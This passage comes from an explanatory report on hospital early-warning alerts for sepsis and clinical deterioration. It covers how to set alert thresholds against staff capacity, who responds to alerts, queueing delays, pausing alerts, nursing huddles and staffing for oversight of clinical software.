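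| Share flagged | Flagged patients who come up | Other patients who come up | Checks done | Checked patients who need care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 6 | 9 | 15 | 9.75 |
| Top 20% | 12 | 8 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 18 | 7 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 24 | 6 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% of patients leaves five places empty. Flagging 20% fills all the places exactly, but flagging 30% does slightly better because the extra flagged patients take places from some low-risk patients whom nobody flagged. At 40%, the newly flagged patients have lower risks and start to take places from the most urgent ones.

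The best threshold is the lower of two values. One is the capacity-matching threshold, which brings up just enough patients to fill the places:

τ = 1 − (*M*/*N* − *p*₀)/*D*, kept between 0 and 1.

The other is a score-based threshold, which gives the highest average risk among the patients who come up. It depends on *p*₀, *D* and the accuracy of the software, but not on how many patients staff can check. When staff have plenty of time, the capacity-matching value is lower, and the hospital sends enough alerts to keep them busy. When staff are short of time, the score-based value is lower, and the hospital sends more alerts than it needs to fill the places, so that the places go to higher-risk patients.

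Chan and colleagues applied this to a plan that the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals were considering. A physician assistant (a clinician who examines and treats patients alongside doctors) would cover 200 patients for an eight-hour shift and check those whom Epic's sepsis model flagged. The risk scores and sepsis cases came from records of 85,160 hospital stays. Chan and colleagues set *p*₀ = 0.1 and *D* = 0.5 after consulting a clinician at the hospitals, rather than measuring them. With these values, the score-based threshold for Epic's model is 0.920.

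The table uses these figures with two invented capacities, 40 checks on a day shift and 20 on a night shift.

| | Day | Night, same threshold | Night, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Patients flagged | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged patients who come up | 24 | 24 | 9.6 |
| Other patients who come up | 16 | 16 | 18.4 |
| Total who come up | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| Possible checks | 40 | 20 | 20 |

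By day, the capacity-matching threshold is 1 − (0.2 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.80, which is below 0.920, so the hospital flags the top 20%. At night the formula gives 1, meaning no alerts, because the 20 patients who come up anyway would fill every place. Without alerts, though, those places would go to a random tenth of the list. The lower value at night is 0.920, so the hospital flags the top 8% and accepts that 28 patients will compete for 20 places.

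In simulations that drew 200 patients at a time from the records, fixed thresholds found up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than the best threshold. A hospital would need about two-thirds more checks to make up a 40% loss. At some capacities, a fixed threshold happens to be the best one, so there is no loss.

Adjusting the threshold can't fully make up for halving the staff, though. In the case study, the top 20% of scores included about 66% of the patients who developed sepsis. By day, a patient who develops sepsis has a chance of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.66, or 43%, of getting a check. At night under the day threshold, only half of the patients who come up for a check get one, so the chance falls to about 21%. Adjusting the threshold to the top 8% of scores would raise it to only 31%, even if that group included the same 66% of patients who developed sepsis.

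The choice of software can matter too. Researchers usually compare models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.826, and a model that Chan and colleagues trained had 0.806. Yet when staff could check only 10 to 30 of the 200 patients, the second model found 13% more sepsis cases on average, and up to 23% more. It did better among the highest scores, which matter most when staff can check few patients. A hospital that chooses software by AUC could therefore choose the worse model for its night shifts.

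These are simulations on past records, and nobody has reported what happens to patients under such thresholds. NewYork-Presbyterian's existing alerts are rule-based. The assumption that chance decides who gets a check is pessimistic if staff look at the highest scores first. When Chan and colleagues tested that case, their threshold still did nearly as well as the best possible one, except when staff could check very few patients. More alerts were better then, because staff would check the highest scores first anyway.

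A bigger weakness is that the formula assumes *D* stays the same however many alerts the hospital sends. Suppose an alert raises the chance of a check by only 0.25 instead of 0.5. By day, the formula then gives a threshold of 0.60, and the hospital flags 80 patients instead of 40 to fill the same 40 places. So the worse staff respond, the more alerts the formula recommends. In the TREWS study, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had recently had many, so the extra alerts could lower *D* further.

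A hospital would also have to decide when to change the threshold. If it dropped from 0.92 to 0.80 at 07:00, the 24 patients with scores between those values would all set off alerts at once, during the nurses' handover. Lowering it in steps later in the morning would be safer.

### Who should answer

A well-chosen number of alerts does little good if no one is assigned to answer them. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes a trial on general wards in which review after an alert was optional. Within 24 hours, staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the 2,906 admissions with a high-risk alert. Hospitals have tried several ways of making one role responsible for responding.

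Duke University Hospital began sending sepsis alerts to rapid response nurses in 2018, after earlier alerts to frontline staff had caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, Sepsis Watch. It covered the emergency department, and its model was not trained to detect sepsis in intensive care. One nurse carried a tablet showing every patient with sepsis or at high risk of it, phoned the emergency doctor about each one, and passed the tablet on at the end of a 12-hour shift. The emergency staff still did all the tests and treatment.

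The rapid response nurse also had to chase treatments that doctors had ordered but nobody had given. At first, the rapid response nurse phoned the charge nurse (the nurse coordinating the shift), who was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. The hospital soon had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. It also added a function to the record system that named the doctor covering each patient, so the rapid response nurse knew whom to call.

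Emergency departments at the University of California San Diego instead sent alerts from COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, to the bedside nurse, who decided whether to tell the doctor. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, explain that nurses open patients' charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not see an alert until opening the right chart. COMPOSER sent only about 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without giving a response, and chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for over half.

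RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends its most serious alerts straight to the rapid response team. Its software, Epic's Deterioration Index, scores patients from 0 to 100, and at 60 or above, team members get a text message with the main reason for the alert. Chief medical officer Andy Anderson told Becker's Hospital Review in 2024 that a planning group had preferred this to alerting the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor because it expected less administrative work and fewer delays.

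Nahass and colleagues have since evaluated the system in 11 of the group's hospitals, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026). *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* tested the same index on four general medicine units at another hospital, where an alert started a procedure that nurses and doctors carried out together.

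| Who answers | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response nurse, who phones emergency staff | Sendak and colleagues | None reported in 2020; a later evaluation was planned |
| Emergency nurse, who decides whether to tell the doctor | Boussina and colleagues | Sepsis deaths 9.5%, against 11.4% expected from earlier trends |
| Rapid response team, by automatic text message | Rutgers Health | Deaths among high-risk patients 18.6%, against 23.1% before |
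| Ward nurses and doctors together | *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* | Emergency escalations 10.4 percentage points lower |
| Physician assistant with a watch list | Chan and colleagues | Simulation only |

None of these studies was a randomised trial, and none compared sending alerts to one recipient with sending them to another. In San Diego, over only five months, deaths fell significantly at one of the two emergency departments but not at the other. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify the doctor, but nurses would tend to do that for patients who looked infected, who would have got antibiotics sooner anyway.

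The New Jersey study is much larger, with 23,132 high-risk patients, but it too compares patients before and after the change. The odds of dying fell by 24% before adjustment for risk and by 18% after it, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. The same programme also introduced staff training and extra alerts in the records. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". That is a fair reading, though the study can't separate the algorithm's effect from the partnership's.

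Even automatic messages did not always lead to a response. The rapid response team was formally called out in 37.5% of high-risk stays after the change, up from 25.3% before. Some of the remaining patients may have had a quick review not recorded as a call-out, or may already have had the care they needed, but the published summary doesn't include this information.

The four-unit study has the strongest design. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sharp difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. The study covered 9,938 patients, but its result applies mainly to those near the threshold, not to the sickest. Its main outcome combined cardiac arrests, transfers to intensive care and calls to the rapid response team, so a call counted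 as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey system was supposed to work by prompting more calls. Both approaches can make sense, since a ward team that treats a patient early may not need to call the rapid response team, but the two results aren't directly comparable.

The trial with optional review also reported fewer cardiac arrests among patients whom staff had reassessed or treated (1.06%) than among the other patients (2.07%). That comparison is weak because staff chose whom to reassess or treat. Patients whose hearts stopped soon after the alert also had less time to be reassessed, and would often have been counted among the other patients for that reason alone.

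Together, the results support giving alerts to a particular role with a procedure to follow, but they don't show which role to choose. A hospital would do better to base that choice on who has time at 04:00, when the bedside nurse may have more patients than usual and the rapid response team may be one nurse covering the whole building.

### What new alerts take time from

Answering an alert properly adds work, at least at first. In New Jersey there were about 12 more rapid response call-outs for every 100 high-risk stays. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, so the extra visits didn't fill ICU beds, but they did take up the time of staff trained in critical care. Many rapid response nurses come from intensive care. If an ICU lends the nurse who answers ward alerts, those alerts reduce the response to alerts inside the ICU.

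Giving all alerts to one person also makes waiting times sensitive to the number of alerts. At Duke, the planners agreed that a single nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Suppose each one takes an average of ten minutes, which is an invented figure. The nurse would then be busy for two-thirds of every hour. When alerts arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard formula for a queue gives an average wait before the nurse starts of

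(share of time busy ÷ share of time free) × average time per alert,

which here is (⅔ ÷ ⅓) × 10, or 20 minutes. In practice the system found about 14 patients a day with sepsis and seven at high risk, a little under one an hour between them. At that rate the same formula gives a wait of under two minutes. The difference between a useful service and a slow one can therefore be a few extra alerts an hour, and a limit based on the daily average will fail in the busy hours.

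Both figures assume that the nurse does nothing else, but the nurses at Duke also cared for patients throughout the hospital. One cardiac arrest at 03:00 could hold up every alert until it was over. If one person is responsible for the alerts, that person needs a named deputy, and an alert should move to the deputy automatically if nobody accepts it within a set time. Otherwise staff will pass it on informally, which carries the risks of offloading near the end of a shift.

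Chan and colleagues raise a related problem with the physician assistant's checks, which cover both new alerts and patients already on treatment. If the assistant checks the patients on treatment first, new alerts get fewer checks than the simulation allowed, and the simulated results are too optimistic. This would probably be worst late in a shift, when the list of patients on treatment is longest.

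At WellSpan, an American hospital group, a 24-hour team of remote nurses takes each sepsis alert from a work queue, reviews the record and contacts the patient's nurse or doctor with a recommended response, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality. This keeps doubtful alerts away from the bedside nurse. But the remote nurse can't see the patient, and the bedside nurse has to interrupt other tasks to answer the message. Staff may also object to a distant person or a computer telling them what to do.

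At Duke, no patient went on the treatment list until the senior emergency doctor had confirmed it. The developers described the software to staff as a tool and avoided the words "artificial intelligence". They also avoided the term "code sepsis", which would have suggested that a special team was taking over. After comments from its doctors, RWJBarnabas Health issued a written guideline that AI tools add to clinical judgement and don't replace it. Such rules settle who decides, but a bedside nurse with two unstable patients may object more to the timing of an alert than to its advice.

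### Holding alerts back

Hospitals can also limit alerts by pausing them. A deterioration system at Duke recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff when the risk crosses the threshold. It then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. The pause is meant to avoid alarm fatigue and let new data come in.

The pause works well if someone acts on the page. If a nurse gets one at 06:15 and leaves it for the day shift, the next page can't come until 12:15. Until then, the day team would depend on the handover to learn about the alert. The first version of Sepsis Watch had a similar feature, a "snooze" that hid a patient for 12 hours. The second version dropped it and kept every patient visible on one of four lists.

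A pause could instead end early at handover. If nobody has recorded an examination by the time the day nurse takes over, the system would send the alert again to the new nurse. The pause could also end when the risk rises sharply. Nahass and colleagues are studying alerts for patients whose scores are climbing quickly, but they have not reported results.

Holding all alerts during handover would delay true alerts as well as false ones. In the invented example, if the unit held alerts from 06:30 to 07:30, the one about the man in bed 4 would reach staff 50 minutes late.

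Alerts during handover should go to someone who is not handing over. The rapid response nurse at Duke could take them, provided the tablet did not pass to a new nurse at the same time as the bedside nurses changed shift. Nobody has tested whether staggering shifts in this way speeds up the response to alerts.

### Finding unfinished work while there is still time

A nurse may accept an alert at 02:00 and still not have taken the blood sample by 05:00. Staff would discover this at the 07:00 handover, too late for the night shift to act. They can discover it earlier in a huddle, a short meeting of the staff on duty.

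*Proactive huddles to reduce missed nursing care* (Vexler, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2025) reports a randomised trial on ten medical and surgical wards of one hospital. Five wards held huddles for three months and five carried on as usual. On weekdays at 11:30 and 19:00, the charge nurse gathered the nurses on shift, usually about four. Each said what she was doing, what was late or unlikely to get done, and what help she needed. The charge nurse then shared out the unfinished tasks. Huddles typically took about five minutes.

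For example, if one nurse had no time to apply a pressure dressing, a colleague would offer to do it. Another nurse might remember during the huddle that she had not asked a doctor to put in a drip, which was delaying a patient's medication.

The 180 nurses who completed the study reported on missed care at the end of three shifts before the huddles began and three afterwards. Missed care fell significantly on the wards with huddles compared with the others. Better communication and cooperation between the nurses explained part of the fall. The nurses also became more aware of what was going on with their patients, but this explained none of it. Vexler and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads prevented nurses from acting on what they noticed.

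If that is right, it matters for alerts, because an alert makes a nurse aware of a problem and awareness alone did not reduce missed care here. Sharing out the work may have mattered more, but the trial can't confirm this because it did not randomise the parts of the huddle separately.

The result may also be less certain than it looks. Nurses rated their own missed care and knew whether their ward had huddles. The statistical analysis allowed for repeated answers from the same nurse, but apparently not for similarities between nurses on the same ward, who share a manager, patients and routines. Each group had only five wards, so one or two improving for other reasons could produce much of the difference.

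The trial excluded ICUs, as well as nurses who worked only nights, and held no night huddle. An ICU could try one at 04:00 on a 19:00–07:00 shift, when three hours remain and staff are at their sleepiest. The charge nurse would need a list of alerts with no completed task, which the software can produce. But a five-minute huddle for a team of ten would take 50 minutes of nursing time, and some nurses could not leave their patients. Having the charge nurse go from bed to bed would take less nursing time.

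### Staffing the work of watching the software

Reviewing alerts, overriding wrong ones and noticing when the software has stopped sending them all take time. Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, argue that hospitals should treat this oversight as work and staff for it. Their editorial in a nursing management journal presents no new data, but offers three hypotheses about "agentic" AI, meaning software that takes a series of actions without a person approving each one.

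Early-warning systems that only send alerts are not agentic, and Park and Newbold say their argument does not apply to the narrow, supervised AI that most hospitals now use. Automatic calls to a rapid response team are slightly closer to being agentic, since nobody decides whether to send them. The advice on staffing is useful for both kinds of system, because a human check protects patients only if somebody has time to do it.

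One hypothesis is that software may take over tasks that hospitals record while weakening coordination that goes unrecorded. Nurses spot trouble partly while doing other things, such as helping a patient to wash or asking a colleague about the next bed. If software takes over routine monitoring and a hospital cuts staff because the recorded workload has fallen, the unit may be less able to catch a deterioration that the software misses. Another hypothesis is that software errors can affect more patients. A tired nurse with four patients can fail four people, while a software fault can affect every patient the software covers at once. An alert system that stopped sending alerts at 04:00 could do this, especially if staff no longer checked for deterioration themselves.

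Park and Newbold present arguments against their own view. The nursing researcher Linda Aiken said in 2018 that every health technology so far had increased the need for nurses, and she could not name one that had saved them time. If AI follows the same pattern, hospitals will notice the extra work, and present nurse-to-patient ratios may be adequate. AI may also detect deterioration sooner than an overstretched nurse could. Park and Newbold reply that agentic systems, unlike earlier technologies, don't need a person to operate them, though they accept that this reasoning may be wrong.

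They recommend measuring how long tasks take before and after a system goes live, and reporting missed care alongside workload. If workload falls while missed care holds steady or rises, something has gone wrong. A unit can estimate the time alerts will take before the system is installed. In a 20-bed ICU with one alert per patient per day, checks of 15 minutes each take five hours of nursing time a day, or two and a half hours per 12-hour shift. If the roster has no room for this work, nurses will have less time for the turning, mouth care and breathing exercises they already put off.
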